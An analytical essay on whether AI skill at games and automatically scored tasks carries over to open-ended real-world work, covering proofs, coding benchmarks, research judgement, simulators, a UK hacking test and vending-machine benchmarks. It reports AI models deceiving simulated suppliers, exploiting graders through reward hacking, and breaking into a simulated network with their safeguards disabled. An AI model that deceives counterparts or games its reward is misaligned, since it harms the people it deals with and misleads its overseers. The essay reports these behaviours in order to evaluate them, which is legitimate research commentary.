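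More exactly, VP ≠ VNP says that no fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰, is enough additions and multiplications to compute the permanent of an n-by-n square. Anthropic's proof shows that the number needed is at least

2^( c · (log n)^(4/3) )

for some constant c above zero. Since n^k equals 2^(k · log n), the bound overtakes any fixed power k once n is large enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker. Both bounds lie far below the cost of the best known method, which is about 2^n.

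Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that mathematicians had developed to address this question. AlphaGo Zero similarly learned Go without studying human games. When a program can check success, a solution doesn't have to resemble anything an expert would have tried.

The proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond what a journal would normally require. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. Writing that statement can be laborious, and so can proving it formally. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes a step so obvious that he left it out of an earlier written proof, but which takes a great deal of work to prove formally. While he was drafting the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of the results that had prompted it,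 so the labor of formalizing may not remain an obstacle.

A problem can be hard even when the rules can score every answer perfectly. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that this was under 10% of the problems the AI received. Proving VP ≠ VNP also doesn't settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computer programs can do more than add and multiply. Fortnow thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is still far out of reach, while Aaronson thinks one could come soon.

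These results show that a game-like score isn't confined to games. The old optimist argument that such skill stays inside artificial pastimes doesn't hold for mathematics, which matters a good deal beyond its own field. But mathematics still shares most of the features of a game, including closed rules, a problem the solver can see in full, and a result nobody can dispute.

### Software tests cover part of the job

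Software tests can score code automatically, much as a game's rules score play. A test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, and many measures of AI coding ability count only whether the AI's changes pass. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, also care about whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with documentation and tests of its own.

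In *Research Update* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured the difference. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could add to the project without further work.

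Four of those 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one failed to do the core job. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Passing the tests therefore did indicate that a useful share of the work was done.

The sample is tiny and the model is old. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a stronger version of the comparison, in which four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models released up to late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have merged only about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

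That figure already allows for the considerable disagreement among maintainers. When METR slipped in human-written changes that the projects had actually merged, the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the standard, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults.

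Newer models still struggle to write code that a maintainer would approve. Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, has more than 20 open-source developers turn their own judgement into grading criteria, which takes over 40 hours a task. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero because the maintainer would refuse the change outright. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the remaining criteria.

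In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The following month Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The scores are weighted, so they do not represent the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, and Cognition has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is unsolved. But the task design is still informative.

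Cognition contrasts FrontierCode's tasks with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The instructions for that task call for a faster replacement for part of a software library, list what the hidden tests will compare and specify the required 5,000-fold speed-up. FrontierCode's instructions are short and informal, and the agent has to work out the rest. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a good developer fixes both, but a test written only for the first would not check the second.

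### Which research is worth doing

Research proposals have no equivalent of a test suite. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can judge AI safety research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. *TASTE* used only the judgements that the researchers said they held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals with a preferred one in each.

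The team estimates that a human researcher agrees with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, that isn't far above chance, since random guessing would match at least 55 of the labels about one time in 25. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. That same month, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP twice in one day.

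Models seem to have more trouble choosing what to study than doing the research, and they do well when the question comes with a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem with such a result and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

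*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly reports that, in political science, the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published but mostly fail to come up with better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published research but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

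Unlike chess results, scores on TASTE and *IdeaTaste* depend on agreement with human researchers, so a model with a better idea than theirs would lose marks for it. A low score could mean poor judgement or just different judgement. Poor judgement is the more likely explanation for a score near chance on pairs that experts found clear, but nobody can prove it in the way that a lost game proves a plan was bad.

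### Whether the gap is growing

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be reliably checked, and on open-ended ones. This distinction explains much of the evidence above, and the way models are trained may explain the gap. According to METR's 2025 study, a popular training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, relies on automatic scoring, so one would expect models to improve most where such scoring exists.

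The gap between passing automatic tests and getting maintainers' approval is clear, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. In METR's 2026 study, the models' success on automatic tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' approval, a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Wang's rerun is consistent with a widening gap, but 92 pairs are too few to be strong evidence.

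A more basic reply is that the boundary between the two kinds of task can move. FrontierCode turned part of a maintainer's taste into a list of criteria that a grader can apply. Developers can also train a grader directly on human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to give each answer a score r so that

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−( r(A) − r(B) ) )

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training then uses r as the reward, so an essay or a research plan gets a score much as a finished game does. METR says that if AI judges work well on messy tasks, the present gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

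But a learned grader is another stand-in, and a model in training can exploit it as the boat exploited the green blocks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at "going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user meant. That is one commentator's impression, and training doesn't always lead to exploitation. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to provoke it with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. This was harder than expected, and how readily exploitation spread from one problem to others depended on the model family.

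Checkmate remains the correct standard however strong the players become, so training can reward a move that every grandmaster would have rejected. A grader that has learned from human preferences has no such independent standard, even when the AI isn't exploiting its flaws. Pooling many judges removes some of their random errors but keeps the mistakes they share. This is a serious reason to doubt that training will carry AI past people in open-ended work the way it did in Go.

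Scoring proposals may not always depend so heavily on people's taste, because researchers could score each one by how the finished project turns out. But that would give only one score per project, months later, whereas a Go program can finish millions of games in a few weeks.

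## Unlimited cheap practice

A network that learns from wins and losses needs many games, because one result is weak evidence about any single move. Suppose one move wins 52% of the time and another wins 50%. By a standard statistical estimate, an experimenter needs nearly 10,000 games with each move to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the moves win 60% and 40% of the time, about 100 games with each are enough. As a player gets better, the remaining improvements tend to be smaller and take more practice to find.

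Chess programs get this practice from a simulator, a program that computes what would happen after each action. The rules of chess determine the result of every move, so the simulator is never wrong. It can run as many games as the hardware allows, and losing one wastes only a little electricity.

A perfect simulator also allows exact resets. In training, AlphaZero examined 800 continuations before each move and returned to the same position after each one. A tenant can't make an offer, hear the landlord's answer, and then go back to before the offer to try a different one.

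The resets let the program label every move, not just every game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that AlphaZero's training reduces. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's parameters small, it is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

Here z is the game's result (1, 0 or −1) and v is the result the network predicted. The sum runs over the possible moves, π(a) is the share of the search spent on move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. Suppose the search was split 80–20 between two moves, while the network rated them equally. The second part is then 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network's probabilities are also 80–20, so training moves the network toward that split. An 80-move game has only one result, but it gives the network 80 of these corrections.

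### The scale of self-play

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, according to Discover. DeepMind reported that after those three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero was even faster, playing 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training and overtaking the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours. That is nearly 1,400 games a second across 5,000 specialized chips, or less than four seconds of one chip's time per game. It also played 24 million games of shogi (Japanese chess) in 12 hours and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours.

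Few tasks outside games allow anything like this. The table shows how long 44 million trials would take for tasks of different lengths, both one at a time and split across 10,000 copies working at once.

| Length of one trial | In sequence | On 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 seconds (an AlphaZero chess game on one chip) | 5 years | 4.5 hours |
| 1 hour | 5,000 years | 6 months |
| 1 day | 120,000 years | 12 years |
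| 3 months | 11 million years | 1,100 years |

A company that can run 10,000 copies of an AI can give it extensive practice at an hour-long task, provided a failed attempt does no damage. That much practice isn't feasible when the outcome takes three months to appear, as with a sales campaign.

Even the last column is optimistic, because running more copies can't speed up steps that depend on each other. AlphaZero updated its network 700,000 times, and later games were played by a network that had learned from earlier ones. If a task needs only 100 rounds of practice and updating, and each round takes three months, learning takes 25 years no matter how many copies run.

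But the table shows how much practice one way of learning takes, which doesn't measure how hard the tasks are. AlphaZero started with only the rules and made random moves at first. People need far less practice. Goldberg calculates that someone who studied one game a minute for 16 hours a day would need 28.5 years to get through 10 million games, yet some grandmasters are only 13. An AI system that starts with useful knowledge might also need far fewer trials than AlphaZero.

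### Watching games is not the same as practising

DeepMind's chess transformer never played a game during training, and its positions came from games between people. This might seem to show that a network can do without practice. Some readers concluded that it had learned chess by watching, and that language models might likewise learn how the world works from text.

Goldberg objects that the games supplied only the positions, and that the network learned from Stockfish's estimate of each legal move in those positions. Goldberg calculates that Stockfish could examine about 250,000 positions for each estimate, or nearly 4 quadrillion for all the estimates together. The network was therefore learning from a superhuman expert rather than from observation.

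Learning only by watching is much harder. A game's result doesn't show which moves deserve credit for it, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. A learner that copies all the winner's moves also copies the winner's mistakes.

Some facts hardly appear in the games. Strong players who are winning avoid repeating positions because repetition can lead to a draw, so their games contain few examples of a repetition turning a winning position into a draw. Goldberg argues that even a perfect learner with access to the full history of each game would find the repetition rule very hard to infer.

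Goldberg's point is a good argument against citing the chess transformer as proof that observation is enough, but it doesn't prove that observation teaches little. The first AlphaGo learned a great deal by imitating human games before it began playing against itself. The point matters for open-world tasks because they rarely have an equivalent of Stockfish. There are plenty of records of people negotiating, managing and persuading, but no program can accurately score each thing they could have said instead.

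Pessimists who want to extend the chess result to such tasks therefore need to explain where the practice or labels would come from. Developers are trying several substitutes for a perfect simulator, which work much better for some tasks than others.

### Drones that learn in simulation

Robots can't practise as much as AlphaZero did, because real machines are slow and break. Engineers usually train a policy network in a simulator and then put it in the real machine, which they call sim-to-real transfer. But the network may learn the simulator's mistakes. For example, if simulated air resistance is slightly too low, the network will learn turns that a real drone can't complete.

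The best-known success is Swift, a racing drone that researchers from the University of Zurich and Intel described in *Nature* in 2023. It flew through a series of gates using its onboard camera and motion sensors. A small policy network set its thrust and turning rates without search. The network had learned in simulation to make progress towards the next gate and avoid crashing.

The team corrected the simulator with data from real flights. First they flew the drone around the course while cameras in the hall recorded exactly where it was. Then they compared these recordings with the drone's own estimates of its position, and with the accelerations the simulator had predicted. For the motion, the corrected simulator has the form

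s′ = f(s, a) + r(s, a)

where f is the original simulator's prediction of the next state and r is the correction they estimated from the flights. The drone's errors about its own position were less regular, so the simulator added random errors of a similar kind. Training then continued in the corrected simulator.

Swift raced against three champion human pilots and won 15 of 25 races. The conditions favoured it in some ways, because the researchers had set up the course and the hall, and the real flights they used for corrections took place there. Swift had not been trained to recover after a crash, which human pilots can sometimes do.

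A drone from Delft University of Technology went further in April 2025, beating human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It had a single forward-facing camera, and its network sent commands straight to the motors. The organizers designed the course and supplied the hardware, so the result depended less on conditions the researchers had chosen.

These drones show that practice in an imperfect simulator can produce real-world skill without search or millions of real flights. They are a counterexample to the claim, made by some optimists, that search-free skill can't transfer to the real world. But drone racing is unusually easy to simulate. Physicists know most of the equations, a flight lasts seconds, and the remaining errors are small enough to measure in a hall. The gates also stay in place, whereas a landlord responds to what the tenant says.

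### Software can be its own simulator

For tasks done on a computer, an AI can practice on a copy of the real program. The copy behaves like the original as long as its inputs and surroundings are the same, so there are no physical effects, such as air resistance, to model incorrectly.

Developers of language-model agents take advantage of this by building training environments. An environment contains an isolated copy of a computer with some software, a task, and a program that checks the result. The task might be to fix a bug, fill in a spreadsheet or order something from a copy of a shopping website. After every attempt the computer returns to a saved state, which restores anything the agent deleted or broke and lets thousands of copies of the agent try the same task from the same starting point.

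A training environment with an automatic checker supplies most of what the rules of chess supply. The checker usually looks only at the end result, so training has to identify which of the agent's actions helped, and there may be several hundred of them. Chess needed only one environment, but training agents for open-world tasks requires many, and somebody has to build each one and its checker. Companies evidently think this is worth the expense. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

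The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds similar environments to measure their hacking ability. Its hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The designers planted a weak route into earlier environments for models to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

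A model started on one computer connected to the network, with no password for any of the company's systems. Its goal was to gain control of the research systems by obtaining the stored code that Windows derives from the research administrator's password. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the success rates below, and the costs are for a typical successful run.

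| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". Progress had been quick. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break into its earlier and much easier simulated network, which took 32 steps, and that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

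The models beat the Zero Energy network the first time AISI tested them on it, so they hadn't needed millions of attempts at it. But they practised a good deal within each run, forming guesses about how the defences worked, designing experiments to test those guesses, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier tests.

The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, and neither a person nor an AI responded to signs of an attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists this among several limits of the test. It is an important limit here because a model could spend 15 hours on failed experiments and lose only time. In a well-defended company, one failed experiment might alert someone who cuts off the attacker and closes the route. AISI reported that its earlier simulated networks also lacked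 active defenders and any penalty for setting off an alert.

Other features of the test also helped. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking and turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error in a router let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so it could skip the stage of breaking into an outer computer.

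Other differences from real companies could mean the test understated the models' abilities. The simulated network was small and lacked real users and the old, half-forgotten systems that large organizations accumulate. Attackers often get in through such users and systems. AISI also notes that a bigger budget or a human helper could have improved the models' results. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences.

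An attacker can also do some of its practice safely. If it finds out which software a company uses, it can install the same software on its own machines, fail there as many times as it needs to, and approach the real network only once the method works. But it can't copy the company's staff, so it can't rehearse against their responses. The Zero Energy result is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can break into well-protected systems that nobody is watching, but weaker evidence about what happens when staff are monitoring them.

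### A simulated shop and real ones

A business depends on people much more than a computer network does. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run both simulated and real shops, which allows a rough comparison.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a year to make as much money as possible from a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The only score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

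A full run simulates a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The leaderboard covers 63 models with an average of five runs each, or more than 300 simulated years if none of them went bankrupt early. A simulator is useful because no company would let models run real shops for that long to find out which one manages best.

The scores are good and rising. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) added results for three newer models. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. A newer model isn't always better, since Claude Opus 5 had earlier made $11,182, more than Opus 5.5.

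AI agents have done worse at running real shops. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money during the first phase, in spring 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that a second phase with newer models had gone much better and that the shop had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. It gave much of the credit to better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, but the agent was still too easy to persuade.

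Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* demonstrated this with a version of the shop in their newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists were trying to make the agent fail, and most customers don't do that. But an agent that people can talk into giving away its stock isn't ready to run a shop by itself, and good results on price and weather would never have revealed the problem.

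The most recent real result is also poor. In September 2026, the month of the latest Vending-Bench scores, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of an AI-run shop that Andon Labs had opened to the public. The reporter found no customers and nothing useful for sale, and the shop was losing money fast. A shop in an expensive city is a harder business than a vending machine with a $2 daily fee, and many human shopkeepers fail at it too. The visit shows that a high Vending-Bench score is a poor guide to whether an AI can run a real shop at a profit, though one visit to one shop can't show how much of the gap comes from the simulator.

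The simulator's limits also affect which behaviour is profitable. All three models that Andon Labs added in September deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier might sue or warn other suppliers, but a simulated one does so only if a programmer included that response. Training models in such a simulator would reward any dishonesty that the simulator didn't penalize.

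### How much real data a simulator needs

Andon Labs improved its simulator by running real vending machines. Based on that experience, it added suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries, bankrupt suppliers and customers who demand refunds to the second version of Vending-Bench. Swift's designers also had to fly a real drone before their simulator was good enough.

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that any accurate simulation requires first gathering a lot of real-world data. The argument is part of his wider case against fearing an AI takeover. Chess engines could improve far past human level inside a computer because the rules of chess were enough to build a perfect simulator. To practise diplomacy or running a factory in simulation, an AI would first have to find out how diplomats and factories behave,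 which takes time that no amount of computing power can remove.

One critic, replying to Lee in the comments, accepts that a superintelligent AI would still need outside data but expects it to build better simulations than human scientists could from the same data. So they disagree about how much real data is enough. That question is more useful than whether simulation can replace reality, and there is some evidence to help answer it.

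A learned simulator can greatly reduce the number of real trials. Engineers train a network, called a world model, to predict what will happen next, rather than writing down the physics themselves, and the agent practises on those predictions. In 2022 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used this method, which they called DayDreamer, on a four-legged robot. The robot started on its back, unable to walk, and after about an hour in the real world it could roll over, stand up and walk. It still needed real trials, but most of its practice took place inside the world model.

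Dreamer 4, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, bears more directly on Goldberg's point about watching. It learned a world model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, which included their key presses and mouse movements, and practised only inside that model. It then found diamonds in the actual game, a task that takes a long series of steps. This is an early result, because it succeeded in under 1% of attempts and Minecraft has closed rules. But it shows how a system can use records of other people's actions to build an environment to practise in, without an engine like Stockfish to label those actions.

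Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, saves trials in a different way. The model starts a task already knowing much of what people have written about it, including what went wrong when they tried. In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026, *Project Fetch*) had Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics program a robot dog to do various tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck on how to connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the teams had completed. It didn't need 44 million attempts at those tasks to do this. The human teams were beginners, though, and Ilie and colleagues say that language models are still far from solving robotics.

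If prior knowledge cuts 44 million three-month trials to 44,000, then 10,000 copies can finish them in five rounds, which takes 15 months instead of 1,100 years. No one has measured the reduction for such long tasks, and it probably varies a lot. It should be largest where people have written down what they tried and what happened, and smallest where companies keep the important knowledge internal or the people who have it never wrote it down.

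A weaker form of Lee's argument holds. Pretraining still depends on real data, because the text records real experience that people took centuries to gain. But an AI can start with that record, and for many tasks the additional data it needs may be small enough to collect. This undermines the optimists' claim that skill at the level of the best game programs requires millions of real trials. It doesn't show that the additional data needed is small for politics, war or running a large business, where each trial takes a long time, the other people adapt, and some failures leave no chance to try again.

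How easy a skill is to simulate has little to do with how harmless it is. For example, hacking is among the easier skills to practise on copies of real systems, while running a shop is among the harder ones.

The same limits apply to testing whether an AI is safe. Another reader of Lee's article points out that a system may behave well in simulation and still cause harm in the real world because the designers left something out of the simulation. For instance, a developer can't learn how an agent would treat a human security team by testing it on a network without one.

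## Whether skill learned in games carries over to other tasks

People who cite a game result as evidence about the wider world assume that something transfers, but they can mean three things. Training on games might make a system better at other tasks. A model's score on games might predict its score on real tasks, whether or not it trained on games. Or a general model might master a game it has never seen, which would suggest that it could also learn an unfamiliar job. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

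Researchers can't use a chess network to test directly whether skill learned in games carries over, because there is no way to give it another task, such as an algebra question. They therefore run these experiments on pretrained general models. A positive result is then possible but harder to interpret, since the skill that improves may have come from pretraining.

### Language models that practise on games

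In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a method they call Visual Game Learning (ViGaL) to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, on two simple games. In the first, a version of Snake with two competing snakes on a 10-by-10 board, the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In the second, it saw an object before and after a turn and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned another 0.1. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded answers more likely.

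The training data contained 36,000 examples of each game and no mathematics problems, but the model still improved on mathematics questions about pictures and on MMMU, a set of questions from many academic subjects. Across three mathematics benchmarks, its average gain was larger than the gain of MM-Eureka, a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The model's combined score on seven Atari games it had never trained on also rose, from 1,253 to 2,251, but the gains were uneven. Ms. Pac-Man alone accounted for 700 of the 998 extra points. The model's score in Pong stayed the same, and in Breakout it fell from 9 to 0.

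SPIRAL, a method from 2025, instead trains a language model by self-play on simple text games. Because one side may have an advantage, it compares each player's result with the usual result for that side. Its developers reported that the training improved the model's reasoning outside the games. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that SPIRAL gives the same reward for a win that comes from knowing that a king beats a queen as for one that comes from calculating expected values, though only the calculation is useful elsewhere.

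Their remedy is to have GPT-4 grade the reasoning. Training then reinforces or discourages a player's turns according to

A = (R − b) · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where R is the result (1, 0 or −1) and b is that side's average result. φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning was. ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepened from turn to turn. Suppose b is 0. A win with abstract, deepening reasoning scores 1.2. A win by rule of thumb, with reasoning that got worse, scores −0.2, so training discourages it even though it won.

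Feng and colleagues used STRATAGEM to train Qwen3-4B-Base on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. On AMC-23, a school mathematics contest, the base model scored 50%, their own rerun of SPIRAL scored 45%, and STRATAGEM scored 60%. STRATAGEM also raised the base model's score from 10% to 20% on AIME24, a harder contest, and from 3.3% to 13.3% on AIME25.

These percentages come from very few problems. Each AIME set has 30, so the doubling means six correct answers instead of three. Across all three contests, which have 100 problems in total, correct answers rose from 24 to 34. By a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The results on bigger test sets are more reliable. STRATAGEM got 76% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, 5 points more than SPIRAL, and about 78% on a programming test, 10 points more than the base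 model.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative comparison in *GlyphBench*. They rebuilt several hundred puzzles and video games to show a language model the screen as a grid of text symbols with a key. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, using about 100,000 episodes of play, then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems with checkable answers. It solved 63.48%, more than the base model and versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code.

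That result is striking, but Reasoning Gym somewhat favours the games because, besides algebra and logic, it includes puzzles and small games that are more like GlyphBench than like programming. Creus Castanyer and colleagues claim only better transfer on this benchmark.

### What the games contribute

Three-card poker contains no geometry, so if a model solves more math contest problems after playing it, most of the knowledge it uses must have come from pretraining. Reinforcement learning may only have taught it to reason at greater length, work through cases or format its answers correctly, and almost any training task might teach the same things.

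There is good reason to take this explanation seriously. Xie and colleagues mention recent work that casts doubt on whether reinforcement learning needs correct answers to learn from. In one such experiment, from 2025, a Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose by 21 points when researchers rewarded it at random and by 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. ViGaL, STRATAGEM and GlyphBench's transfer test all used Qwen models, so replicating their results on a different family would be very useful.

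But the choice of game seems to matter. In ViGaL, Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, while the rotation game helped more with questions about angles and lengths. A general habit of reasoning for longer would not obviously produce that pattern. GlyphBench's comparison also suggests that the training task matters, because all three trained versions were trained with reinforcement learning and the one that played games did best.

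Some of the benefit also came from outside the games. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write hints for the prompts, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distance (the number of squares across plus the number up or down). A model that follows this hint is practising coordinate arithmetic. In STRATAGEM, GPT-4 gives higher grades to reasoning that looks like mathematics. SPIRAL, which relies on wins and losses alone, scored below the base model on AMC-23 in Feng and colleagues' rerun, though by only two problems.

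The most plausible reading is that games draw out and sharpen abilities a model already has from pretraining, and that which abilities improve depends on the game. None of these experiments shows a model learning a new subject from a game. Pretrained models can therefore carry skill from games over to other tasks, contrary to what some optimists say. But pessimists can't extend this finding to AlphaZero or DeepMind's chess transformer, which had no broader knowledge to draw out.

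Robots offer another test because their actions differ so much from a game player's. Robots already practice in simulators, but those imitate the robot's own task, which video games usually don't. D2E, a 2025 project, trained a model on more than 1,300 hours of people using desktop computers, mostly to play games. The data included the players' key presses and mouse movements for 259 of those hours, and a second network inferred the actions from the video for the rest. After further training on robot tasks, the model succeeded in 96.6% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and 83.3% on a navigation benchmark.

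The idea is promising because game recordings are far cheaper than robot recordings. But the LIBERO score doesn't show how much the games helped, because LIBERO supplies its own demonstrations and robot models without any game training have also scored above 90% on it. Measuring transfer requires comparing the same model trained with and without the game recordings, ideally when robot data are scarce.

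### Why a correlation between scores is not transfer

A developer may want to use games as a cheap test without training models on them. For this, it is enough that models that do well on games also do well on other tasks.

*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,000 game questions and 400 questions about real images and videos, matching the two sets by the kind of reasoning required. A game question might be about which face of a cube ends up on top after a series of rolls, and a real-world one might be about a step in assembling IKEA furniture. The correlation between the models' overall scores on the two sets was 0.935, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, and the correlation between their rankings was also 0.935.

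The team then tested a mild form of transfer. They gave four of the models one randomly chosen solved game example before each real-world question. Average accuracy fell by 1.34 points overall. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points on questions about satisfying several constraints at once, but fell by 4.92 points on questions that depend on noticing small visual details.

There is no contradiction between the correlation and the drop. Suppose a model's score in each setting is the sum of a general ability, which counts in both, and a part specific to that setting. Suppose also that general ability varies across the 25 models with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each specific part with a standard deviation of 4. The correlation is then

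15² / (15² + 4²) = 225 / 241 ≈ 0.93

These numbers are invented, but they show how a correlation like the one Liu and colleagues measured could arise. Suppose a developer trains one of the models on the game questions, and this improves only the part specific to games. Its game score goes up but its real-world score doesn't, so the game score is no longer a good guide to how that model does on real-world tasks. We can't tell from the original correlation whether training would improve the general ability or the part specific to games.

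Liu and colleagues' experiment isn't a strong test of this either. It showed the model a single example, which is far less than training would provide. The example often came from an unrelated task and included the final answer without the reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish that models reason the same way in both settings.

The correlation also depends on including very weak models. The 25 models range from ones with 2 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of mid-2026, and almost any two tests would rank those extremes the same way. Among the strongest models, the rankings agree much less. The overall scores below are derived from the averages that Liu and colleagues report.

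| Model | Game questions | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.9% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.4% | 58.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Qwen3.8-27B by more than 23 points on the games but by only about one point on the real images, a difference well within the margin of error for 400 questions. Anyone choosing between these models for real-world use would learn little from the game scores.

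The "real-world" tasks here are also limited to questions about photographs and videos, each with a known answer. The models don't have to act, deal with the consequences or decide what the goal is. Running Andon Labs' shops is closer to an open-world task, and a high score in the simulator was a poor predictor of how well a model ran a real shop.

### Learning an obscure board game

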